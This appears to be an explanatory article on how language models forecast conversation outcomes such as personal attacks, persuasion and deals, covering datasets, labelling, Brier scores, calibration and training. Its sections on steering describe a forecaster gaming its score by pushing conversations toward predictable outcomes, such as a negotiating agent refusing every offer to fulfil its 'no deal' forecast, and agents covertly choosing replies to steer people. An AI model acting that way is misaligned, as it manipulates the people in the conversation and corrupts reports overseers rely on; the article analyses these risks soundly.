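# Can language models forecast how a conversation will turn out without steering it?

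## What a conversation forecast is and how it can change the conversation

A conversation forecast is an estimate, made before a conversation ends, of the probability that a specified outcome will occur in it, such as a personal attack, a change of mind or a deal. Most recent forecasters are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers can adapt these programs to read a transcript and return a probability. A forecast can affect the conversation if the speakers read it or if the program that makes it is one of the speakers.

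### An estimate after every utterance

Suppose two volunteers, Ana and Ben, are writing a web page on the history of their town and disagree about when its bridge opened. Ana asks where the date 1931 comes from, and a forecaster following the conversation estimates the probability of a personal attack at 0.10. Ben answers that everybody in town knows it, and the forecast rises to 0.20. Ana writes that this is not a source and asks again, which brings it to 0.35. Ben asks whether she has ever opened a book about the town, and the forecast jumps to 0.60. Then Ana admits that she is new to the subject and asks which book he would start with, and the forecast falls to 0.30.

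The tension in this exchange comes from the order of the comments: a request, a brush-off, the same request, and a jab. Nobody has insulted anybody. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives a real example from two Wikipedia editors, in which no single comment is offensive but a reader can sense trouble in the dismissive answers to repeated questions. Researchers say a conversation derails when a civil discussion turns into personal attacks.

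Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write the task as

ŷₜ = P(event | conversation(t))

where conversation(t) is everything that the speakers have said up to time t. Each new utterance enlarges the conversation, so the model has to produce a new estimate.

Forecasting is different from classifying a finished transcript, such as naming the winner of a debate or detecting that somebody lied. A program with the whole transcript only has to find the insult, if there was one. A forecaster has to predict it earlier, from less evidence. The number of comments left is also unknown, a difficulty that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call the unknown horizon. Much of the earlier research avoided this problem by using a fixed number of comments from the start, or by assuming that the time of the event was known. Neither works in practice. A program that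 read only the first two comments would have missed Ben's jab about the book, and one that waited for ten might not make a forecast before the attack.

Estimating a probability is also different from raising an alert. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, treat the two as separate parts of a forecasting system. The usual rule is to raise an alert as soon as the estimate passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Ana and Ben's conversation would have set off an alert after the fourth comment, just before the tension eased. Waiting one more comment would have avoided that false alarm, but in another conversation the next comment could be the attack. How long to wait depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late one. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, note that early alerts may be preferable where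 safety is critical, while a busy customer-support desk may care more about avoiding false ones.

### Which outcomes people forecast, and why

Researchers have studied hostility, persuasion and agreement more than other outcomes. The case for forecasting hostility is the most practical. Software that detects abusive comments can act only after someone has posted them. A forecast could let a moderator check on a conversation earlier, or let the speakers notice that it is becoming hostile.

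Persuasion is easy to study on the Reddit forum Change My View, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a "delta" to replies that change their view, so the forum keeps a record of successful arguments. Someone who could see that their argument was failing could try another. Charities, campaigners and salespeople would find this information useful, and so would the people they are trying to persuade.

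Agreement usually means a deal in a negotiation. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies negotiations because their outcomes are easy to quantify afterwards and depend on goals and feelings that the speakers only partly reveal. The uses it suggests for forecasts include studying how strategy and social structure affect bargaining, intervening to improve conversations, and assessing how far to trust a source of data.

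Other outcomes matter in particular settings. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) forecasts whether a person texting a crisis line will abandon the session, so that a counsellor who is warned could take care with the next reply or bring in a supervisor.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

A forecast of 0.60 means that about six in ten conversations like this one turn into an attack. A calm ending doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because this conversation may have been one of the other four. Checking a forecaster therefore takes many conversations.

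Forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that outcomes given probability p occur in a share p of cases. Of all the conversations that received a forecast of 0.8, about 80% should contain an attack. But calibration alone is a weak test. The table shows why by comparing the Brier scores of a forecaster that gives four conversations four different numbers and one that always gives 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an attack and 0 for none. Lower scores are better.

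| Conversation | Forecast | Attack? | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | yes (1) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it gave all four conversations 0.5 and half of them ended in an attack. But it is useless to a moderator who has time to watch only one of them and must choose which, and any alert threshold would flag all four or none. The other forecaster used each number only once, so four cases are too few to judge its calibration. Its numbers do separate the conversations, though, and its Brier score is lower.

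People often complain that differences between Brier scores look small, as the gap between 0.20 and 0.25 does. Sicilia and colleagues therefore often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. If the reference always predicts the average outcome, the forecaster in the table has a skill score of 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20, meaning it accounts for 20% of the variance in the outcomes.

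The statistician Dean Foster and the game theorist Sergiu Hart locate the fault of the constant forecaster more exactly. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% and 0% on alternate days and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

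To compute them, one groups the cases that received the same forecast. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often the event happened in that group. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low when cases with the same forecast mostly turn out the same way. A forecaster that always gives the average rate has no calibration error, so its Brier score consists entirely of the refinement score. A forecaster that gives 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one separates the days perfectly, but its probabilities are wrong. Its Brier score is 0.0625, much better than the constant forecaster's, and changing its forecasts to 100% and 0% would make it perfect.

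The Brier score has another useful property: it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call the Brier score the standard and most widely used rule of this kind. The proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

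q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, and the second does not contain p. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 1.0 has an expected score of 0.30. Many reasonable-looking rules do not give the honest report the best expected score. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

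All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. In the formula, it means that q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. If the report can change q, it can also change the second term, which is 0.25 for a conversation with a 50% chance of ending in an attack and below 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. A forecaster could then improve its score by making the conversation more predictable, whether that made an attack more or less likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how this affects the forecaster's honesty.

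### Bystanders and participants

How a forecast could change the outcome depends partly on whether the forecaster takes part in the conversation. A bystander forecaster is a model that forecasts a conversation it takes no part in, like the one reading Ana and Ben's comments. A participating model, such as a chatbot that estimates whether its customer is about to give up, is one of the speakers, so its words help cause the outcome. The same language model can fill either role.

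The difference shows up in what the probability is made of. Go back to the moment when the forecast stood at 0.60 and Ana was about to answer. Suppose she had a two-thirds chance of sending something sharp, after which the probability of an attack would be 0.75, and a one-third chance of sending something conciliatory, after which it would be 0.30. The overall forecast is the weighted average:

⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.60

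A bystander estimates the weights like any other facts about Ana. If Ana were a chatbot making its own forecast, the weights would describe its own behaviour, and it could lower the forecast from 0.60 to 0.30 by sending the conciliatory reply.

The figures 0.75 and 0.30 are conditional forecasts, estimates of the outcome if a particular reply is sent next. Nguyen and colleagues compute them for counselling sessions. Their system generates ten plausible counsellor replies, forecasts the outcome after each, and counts the moment as pivotal if the forecasts differ widely. The counsellor still writes the actual reply, so the system doesn't take part in the conversation. But a model that did take part would need only these forecasts to choose its reply.

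### Influence and steering

Influence is any change a forecast makes to the probability of the outcome, intended or not. If Ana sees 0.60 on her screen and softens her answer, the forecast has influenced the conversation.

Steering means choosing a forecast or a reply, by search or through training, because of the outcome it brings about. The forecaster that showed Ana 0.60 did not steer if 0.60 was its best estimate and it would have shown the same number however she was going to react. Suppose instead that its developers found that people write more politely when they see a higher number, so they tuned it to show 0.80. Ana might send the same gentle reply, but she could no longer take the number as an estimate, because the developers chose it for its effect.

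People often forecast an outcome in order to change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that people predict health outcomes in order to cure disease. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the system works well, the collisions it predicts don't happen. A warning that a conversation is about to derail is meant to work the same way. Requiring forecasts not to steer a conversation is a narrower demand than requiring them to have no influence, which would rule out most of their uses.

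### Three routes from a forecast to its conversation

The most familiar way a forecast changes a conversation is that somebody reads it and acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict, takes up an old distinction from economics between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which do. A forecast in a researcher's log file is private until a moderator sees it or a tool shows it to the speakers as they type. A warning may then lead Ana to soften her reply, or it may convince her that Ben is about to attack and that she should attack first. A warning that works looks like a false alarm in the record. If Ana reads 0.60 and the exchange stays calm, the forecast has a squared error of 0.36, whether or not the warning is what kept it calm.

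Such records lead to the second route, in which developers train or select the model on outcomes that it influenced. This can favor a model that steers conversations, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company tries out several versions of a forecaster on live discussions and keeps the one with the best Brier score. One version gives honest, middling probabilities. Another predicts that an attack is nearly certain, and its readers become so defensive that an attack nearly always follows, so this version gets the better score. Krueger and colleagues describe the same problem for a system that recommends articles and is graded on how well it predicts clicks. It can get better at predicting its readers, or it can change who its readers are and what they like until they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first of these learning and the second steering. A model that takes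 part in the conversation can steer it even if nobody reads the forecast. For example, a negotiating program that is rewarded for accurate forecasts could predict that there will be no deal and then refuse every offer.

On the third route, the model uses the forecast to pick its next reply. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a negotiating program that drafted several messages, simulated how the conversation would continue after each one, and sent the message with the highest expected reward. Recent systems do this with much larger language models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a negotiating agent plays out each candidate message against a model of its opponent. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a prompt for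 a model to forecast the final outcome of each candidate strategy and select the one most likely to achieve the speaker's goal. The other party sees only the replies chosen this way, not the forecasts.

Whether a language model can forecast a conversation without steering it therefore depends on how its forecasts can affect the conversation. A model that only observes cannot steer if nobody reads its forecasts and its training data come from conversations it never influenced. Forecasts that people read will almost certainly influence the conversation, but whether the model is also steering depends on how developers train it and choose between versions of it. A model that chooses its replies by their forecast outcomes is steering by definition, however accurate its forecasts are. The remaining questions are which outcomes it may pursue and whether the other speaker knows it is steering.

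## The recorded conversations and how their outcomes are labelled

A conversation forecaster learns from past conversations with recorded outcomes. Researchers get these conversations by collecting public discussions from the internet or paying strangers to talk to each other.

For *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article, to forecast personal attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil enlarged this collection and added discussions from Change My View, and Tran and colleagues later roughly tripled the Change My View part. For *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) collected threads from GitHub, where programmers develop software together. For *Winning Arguments*, a study of persuasion, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected Change My View discussions from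 January 2013 to August 2015, along with the deltas.

Four other datasets come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), one worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), workers haggled over items from real advertisements on the website Craigslist. In the dataset from Lewis and colleagues, workers divided up books, hats and balls. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) had workers play campsite neighbours who had to share out food, water and firewood.

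Sicilia and colleagues also use two collections in which an institution decides the outcome: debates over whether to delete a Wikipedia article, and oral arguments before the US Supreme Court.

| Dataset | Speakers | Size | Outcome | Who sets the label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations Gone Awry, Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors | 4,188 conversations | Personal attack | Crowd workers | Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil |
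| Conversations Gone Awry, Change My View | Reddit users | 19,578 conversations | Removal of a rude comment | Forum moderators | Tran and colleagues |
| GitHub threads | Programmers and software users | 159 toxic, 207 non-toxic | Toxic comment | Two researchers, with help from GPT-4o | Imran and colleagues |
| Winning Arguments | Reddit users | 20,626 discussions | Delta | The person who posted the opinion | Tan and colleagues |
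| PersuasionForGood | Hired pairs | 1,017 conversations | Donation | The person asked to give | Wang and colleagues |
| CraigslistBargain | Hired buyers and sellers | 6,682 conversations | Price, or no agreement | The pair, by entering a deal | He and colleagues |
| Deal or No Deal | Hired pairs | 5,808 conversations | Division of items, or no agreement | The pair, by entering a deal | Lewis and colleagues |
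| CaSiNo | Hired pairs (846 people) | 1,030 conversations | Points, satisfaction, liking for the partner | The pair, by entering a deal and answering a survey | Chawla and colleagues |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | Wikipedia editors | 8.6 turns per debate on average | Deletion of the article | The editor who closes the debate | Sicilia and colleagues |
| Supreme Court arguments | Justices and lawyers | 218 turns per argument on average | Win for the petitioner | The Court | Sicilia and colleagues |

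Papers differ on the size of the enlarged Change My View set. The table gives the count from Tran and colleagues, who built the set. Kim and colleagues report its size as 20,576.

Several of these collections are available through ConvoKit, a free Python library. As Chang, Chiam and colleagues (2020) explain in *ConvoKit*, researchers used to publish each dataset in its own format, with its own code. ConvoKit stores them in one format. A corpus contains conversations, a conversation contains utterances, and each utterance has exactly one speaker. Each utterance also includes the ID of the one it answers, so a program can rebuild a branching Reddit thread. ConvoKit stores labels such as "ended in an attack" in a table of extra information attached to the conversation. A researcher can therefore run the same forecaster on talk pages and Reddit threads with few changes. Tran and colleagues released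 their tools for comparing forecasters as part of the library.

### How researchers choose and pair the conversations

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of English Wikipedia's talk pages. Only about 1% of the comments are antisocial, so reading at random would have found few attacks. They first ran Perspective, a program that scores comments for toxicity, to find candidates. They selected a conversation as a candidate attack if a comment scoring at least 0.6 followed only comments scoring below 0.4, and as a candidate calm conversation if every comment scored below 0.4. They also required the attacker to be one of the two people who began the conversation, which excluded strangers who joined only to insult someone.

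Three crowd workers then read each candidate attack the program had chosen, in context, and the researchers kept only the 14% of conversations that all three said ended in a personal attack. Other workers looked for rudeness earlier in the conversations, which ruled out another 5% of the attack conversations and 1% of the calm ones. Finally, the researchers matched each attack conversation with a calm one from the same talk page, taking the closest in time if there were several, and discarded any without a match. This left 635 pairs.

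Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reached 4,188 conversations by repeating the procedure on longer exchanges, with at least four comments before the attack. They also made the two conversations in each pair similar in length. On Change My View, they paired conversations that were under the same original post.

Discussions of politics and religion attract more attacks than most, so a model could do well on unpaired data just by recognizing the subject. Pairing conversations about the same article prevents this, and the model has to use how the editors talk to each other. But a moderator would want to know that an article on a disputed war is riskier than one on beetles, and training on pairs doesn't teach a model this.

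Tan and colleagues paired arguments by their vocabulary. For each line of argument that earned a delta, they found the one under the same post that earned none and had the most similar opening reply. They measured similarity as

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the". If two replies use 72 different words between them and share 18, their similarity is 0.25. This produced 4,263 pairs in which the two sides tend to make similar points in different ways. The pairs don't match for length, and longer replies tend to win. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which they cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one.

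### What a half-and-half dataset does to a probability

Pairing also makes exactly half the conversations end in an attack, far more than on a real forum. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge this as a practical limitation, and it matters a lot to anyone who receives the alerts.

An imaginary forecaster raises an alert in 70% of conversations with an attack and 30% of those without. On a balanced dataset, 70% of its alerts would be correct. If only 5% of conversations on a forum end in an attack, the same forecaster would raise 35 correct alerts (70% of 50) and 285 false ones (30% of 950) in 1,000 conversations. Only 11% of its alerts would then be correct, and a moderator would probably stop reading them.

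The probabilities need correcting too. If p is a calibrated forecast on balanced data and r is the real share of conversations that end in an attack, the corrected forecast p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × r / (1 − r)

With r at 5%, a forecast of 0.60 becomes about 0.07. The formula assumes that the dataset's calm conversations are typical of calm conversations in general, which is probably false because each one comes from a page or post that also produced an attack. To find out whether a forecaster is calibrated on a real forum, developers would have to test it on an ordinary sample of that forum's conversations.

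### What the hostility labels measure

On Change My View, a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for breaking the rule against being "rude or hostile to other users". This label reflects what moderators care about in practice, but a rude comment may stay up because no moderator saw it. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warn that some conversations contain toxic comments that nobody flagged. No one checked that the earlier comments were civil either, so a model can get credit for forecasting an attack when the speakers were already insulting each other.

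The GitHub data give some idea of how many toxic conversations a "calm" group might contain if nobody checks it. Imran and colleagues looked for calm threads among those posted just before or after a toxic thread in the same project, and 23 of the 230 they classified were toxic. Without this check, a tenth of the GitHub comparison group would have been mislabelled, though the proportion on Change My View may be quite different.

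Wrong labels can harm some training methods more than others. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, tried a training method meant to produce earlier forecasts. The forecasts came earlier with a small loss of accuracy on high-quality data, but on low-quality data the method spread the noise in the labels and performed much worse.

The Wikipedia labels are cleaner but cover a narrower range of behaviour. Keeping only unanimous verdicts favours obvious attacks, and Zhang and colleagues note that the toxicity program may have missed subtler ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the dataset probably contains few conversations in which tempers rose and then cooled, because the workers filtered out those with any earlier rudeness. A forecaster trained on it therefore has few examples of recovery to learn from.

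The way the GitHub threads were selected makes forecasting look easier than it is. Imran and colleagues began with 198 toxic threads and dropped 34 in which the toxicity came without warning, plus five on which they could not agree. Dropping the 34 makes sense for a study of warning signs, but a forecaster in use would also meet sudden outbursts. When they looked for warning signs, the researchers also already knew that the threads had turned toxic, which makes the signs easier to see.

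### What deltas, donations and deals measure

The person who posted the opinion awards the delta and has to explain what changed, so it is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But a delta is either awarded or not, with no way to record a partial change. Someone who goes from certain to fairly sure may not award one, and someone who changes their mind a month later may never return to the thread. A delta also goes to one reply, even though several may have caused the change. It partly reflects when that reply arrived, as well as how good it was. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Arriving early helped even among people new to the forum, so experienced debaters getting there first doesn't fully explain the advantage.

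Donations cost money, so they are harder to fake. In PersuasionForGood, people entered the amount privately after the conversation. Wang and colleagues examined 236 people who had agreed to donate during the conversation, and 88 of them (37%, though the paper reports 43%) then gave nothing. A model trained to predict what people agree to would therefore often be wrong about what they do. The donations were small, averaging $0.35. Everyone who could donate had taken part in a conversation, so we can't tell from the data who was persuaded and who would have given anyway.

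The bargaining games have small stakes as well. Lewis and colleagues paid $0.15 per conversation, with a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. Pairs scored zero if they failed to agree, and 80.1% reached a deal. The rest include pairs who gave up and pairs who entered two different versions of the deal, so "no deal" sometimes means a misunderstanding. CaSiNo participants earned more. They received $2 plus 8.33 cents a point, so a perfect score added about $3 and walking away added about 42 cents. On the Craigslist task, the researchers gave each buyer a target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of the asking price, but nothing was actually sold. People spending their own money might hold out longer or get angrier.

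Even when the stakes are real, researchers have to decide what counts as success. Chawla and colleagues found that some campers who scored badly were still satisfied, because they thought their partner had good reasons for wanting the items. For such a negotiation, a forecast of points and a forecast of satisfaction would differ, and both could be right. Sicilia and colleagues chose whether both campers were happy as their outcome.

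A Supreme Court ruling shows clearly which side won. But the justices rule after the hearing and have also read written arguments, so the transcript leaves out much of what decides the case. The ruling also differs from an outcome such as a personal attack, which happens within the conversation.

### Earlier influences on the conversations

All of these people talked under rules or instructions that affected how their conversations went. Change My View requires posters to explain their view in at least 500 characters and to answer challengers promptly. Tan and colleagues note that the forum added some of its rules after it opened, so the records include discussions held under different rules.

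The researchers coached the hired workers. Before negotiating, the CaSiNo workers watched a video that encouraged them to start with high offers and discuss their preferences. The persuaders in PersuasionForGood received tips with example sentences. A model that learns that a tactic tends to come before success may therefore be learning from people who used the tactic because the researchers had recommended it.

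Moderators affect the records in a less visible way. Suppose they intervene by private message in half of all tense discussions, chosen at random. An attack follows in 20% of those discussions and in 60% of the rest. The records will show attacks in 40% of tense discussions, and a model trained on them will forecast 0.40. This forecast is correct as long as moderators keep intervening in half of the discussions. If the forum decides that 0.40 is low enough for moderators to stop intervening, the risk rises to 0.60.

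When a comment is missing, the transcript no longer shows everything the other speakers were reacting to. Tran and colleagues therefore left out every conversation with a deleted comment, unless moderators had removed the comment for hostility.

Forecasts may also affect the conversations that are recorded in the future. Kim and colleagues mention that companies have already put conversation forecasting into products. An ordinary transcript doesn't show whether a speaker saw a warning before replying.

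### Consent, language and conversations with AI

Wikipedia editors and Reddit users write in public but for each other, and researchers collected their comments in bulk. ConvoKit also makes it easy to follow one speaker through many arguments, which helps researchers but is uncomfortable for the speaker. The hired workers knew they were doing a task, but not always what it was about. In PersuasionForGood, the people being persuaded knew only that they would be talking about a charity. They had also filled in questionnaires about their personality and moral values. Wang and colleagues argue that a real persuasion system should explain why it collects such information and get people's active consent to use it.

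Almost all the conversations are in English, and many of the speakers are American. The workers hired for CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal were all in the United States, and Imran and colleagues excluded GitHub threads in other languages. This matters especially for hostility, because a blunt question may sound rude to one group but normal to another. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard list cultural differences among the causes of derailment. Sicilia and colleagues add that language models may be worse at judging their own uncertainty in other languages, especially those with little training data.

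All ten datasets in the table record people talking to people, so a forecaster trained on them may not work when one speaker is a machine. Lewis and colleagues also had workers bargain with four versions of their negotiating program, after telling them that the partner was human. The workers and the program agreed between 57.2% and 76.5% of the time, less often than pairs of people did, so a forecaster trained only on human pairs would have predicted too many deals.

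Those tests used programs much simpler than current language models, and the outcome was settled as soon as the chat ended. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may act on the answer weeks later. To forecast such outcomes, developers would need to follow people after the conversation, with their consent. They would also need to record which version of the model took part, because the next version may reply differently.

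## How a language model turns a transcript into a probability

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers can forecast a conversation's outcome by reading one of these probabilities or by taking a number from an answer the model writes. They can improve the forecasts by training the model on conversations with known outcomes or by adjusting the numbers it produces.

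### Reading the probability of "yes"

The developer gives the model an unfinished transcript and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the conversation will end in a personal attack. The forecast is the probability that the answer begins with the token "yes":

P(yes) = exp(Z_yes / τ) / Σₜ exp(Zₜ / τ)

Zₜ is the score of token t, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ is usually 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. This formula, called the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

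Suppose Ana is about to answer Ben's jab about the book, and the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 2.72. If the exponentials for all other tokens add up to 1, P(yes) is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. A developer who counted only "yes" and "no" would get 0.73, because that calculation leaves out other ways to begin an answer, such as "Probably". In the models that Sicilia and colleagues trained for the task, this difference averaged at most about one percentage point. A model without this training may put much more probability on other openings.

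This method gives the same number every time and can produce any value between 0 and 1. But it requires access to the scores, which companies don't always provide. Sicilia and colleagues used it on Meta's open Llama-2 models but relied on written answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. With an open model, developers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

### Asking for a number

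The other method is to ask the model for the probability directly. Sicilia and colleagues told the models to answer in the form "OUTCOME = 70%". A small program called a parser then searched the answer for a percentage, a ratio or a decimal between 0 and 1, in that order. A parser that takes the first percentage would misread "Only 10% of these disputes turn nasty, but I would say 0.6 here" as a forecast of 0.10, so the researchers removed explanations before looking for the number.

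The rating scale also affects which probabilities a model can express. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, asked the model for a rating k from 1 to 10 and converted it to a probability with p = (k − 1)/9. The model can easily express complete certainty, since 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, but it can't express an even chance, because 5 becomes 0.44 and 6 becomes 0.56.

A model may also give a different number each time it is asked. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four recent models whether cancer drug trials would be completed. Repeated forecasts typically varied by about two percentage points, but DeepSeek's jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials it forecast more than once. Developers can average several forecasts.

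*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that combines the two. The developer starts the model's answer with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. If the probabilities are 0.5 for 6, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 2, the estimate is the weighted average of the midpoints 0.65, 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.60. A written answer would most likely have been a number starting with 0.6, which wouldn't show that the model had also given some probability to a much lower number.

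Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or stated numbers are better calibrated, partly because of how they measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt in which they read the token probability. This reversed which method looked better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They tested factual questions, where the number is the chance that the model's own answer is right. A conversation forecast is about what other people will do, so a method that is clearly better calibrated on factual questions might not be better calibrated on conversations.

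### Training on known outcomes

To train token-based forecasts, developers compare each forecast p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The usual measure is the log loss:

loss = −[o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]

Sicilia and colleagues used P(yes) for p and P(no) for 1 − p. If an attack follows, the log loss is 0.51 for a forecast of 0.60 and 3.00 for a forecast of 0.05. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. The training program calculates how each of the model's weights affects the loss and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. If the event happened, the push on the score for "yes" is proportional to 1 − P(yes), so a forecast of 0.05 gets more than twice the push of a forecast of 0.60.

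Developers also have to decide where to cut the training conversations. Tran and colleagues trained their derailment models on everything before each conversation's final comment. Sicilia and colleagues cut each one at a random point, which trains the model to forecast early in a conversation as well as late.

Stated forecasts need a different kind of training. The parser reads the probability from finished text, and a tiny change in the model's weights doesn't turn "60%" into "60.01%", so the training program can't calculate which way to adjust the weights. Developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be a proper score with its sign reversed, such as −(p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

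Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, had a model answer each question eight times and compared each reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, o) − (1/K) Σⱼ S(pⱼ, o)

S is the reward and K is the number of answers. If the model gives four answers, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, about a conversation that ended in an attack, their rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Subtracting the average from each reward gives A values of −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, so training makes the two higher forecasts more likely. This conversation moves the model's forecasts towards 1, and a calm one would move them towards 0. If six in ten similar conversations end in an attack, these effects balance at 0.60.

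Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. Training with a Brier reward improved the model's Brier score on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. A reward based on log loss gave a similar Brier score and better calibration, although in theory both rewards encourage honest forecasts.

Answers without a usable number need a reward too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a strict rule that gives them the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a softer one that gives them 0.25. Even under the softer rule, an honest forecaster gains nothing by leaving out the number, because if it believes the probability is q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is never above 0.25.

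Sicilia and colleagues used an earlier form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from example answers it had not produced itself. The most successful examples came from grouping similar conversations and calculating the share of each group that had the outcome being forecast. If six of ten similar conversations had ended in a deal, the example answer was 60%.

All of this training used events that were already over, so the forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes.

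### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its numbers. The correction that Sicilia and colleagues use works for both kinds of forecast and has three steps:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

z′ = z/τ − β

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z′))

The correction first converts the probability to log-odds, which are zero for an even chance and have no upper or lower limit. It then divides by a temperature τ, subtracts a bias β, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, if the original forecast is 0.90, the temperature is 2 and the bias is 0.5, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.60 and the corrected forecast is 0.65. With the same settings, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.43 and a forecast of 0.10 becomes 0.17. The temperature pulls extreme forecasts towards 0.5, and the bias lowers all of them.

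The adjustment for a forum where attacks are rare is a special case of this correction, with the temperature set to 1 and the bias β set to ln((1 − r)/r), where r is the real share of conversations that end in an attack. If r is 5%, β is 2.94.

Sicilia and colleagues chose τ and β using about 250 conversations with known outcomes from each dataset. A correction like this can greatly improve an overconfident model's forecasts. In the cancer trial study, DeepSeek gave exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and a similar correction lowered its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148. But the correction can't change the order of the forecasts, so a model that gives a calm conversation a higher risk than a tense one will still do so afterwards.

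A simpler aid is to state in the prompt how often the outcome occurs in similar conversations. Sicilia and colleagues, for example, told the models that this type of conversation ends in a personal attack about half the time, and then asked about the specific conversation.

### The FortUne Dial study

Sicilia and colleagues tested these methods on eight tasks, which they named FortUne Dial. The models had to forecast personal attacks on Wikipedia and on Change My View, article deletions, Supreme Court rulings, donations, and the results of three bargaining tasks. Each task had up to 550 test conversations, all cut off at a random point. The models were GPT-4, Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two smaller Zephyr-style models. They date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

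The table shows how well the larger models forecast when the prompt included the average outcome. The skill score compares each model's forecasts with a baseline that always predicts that average.

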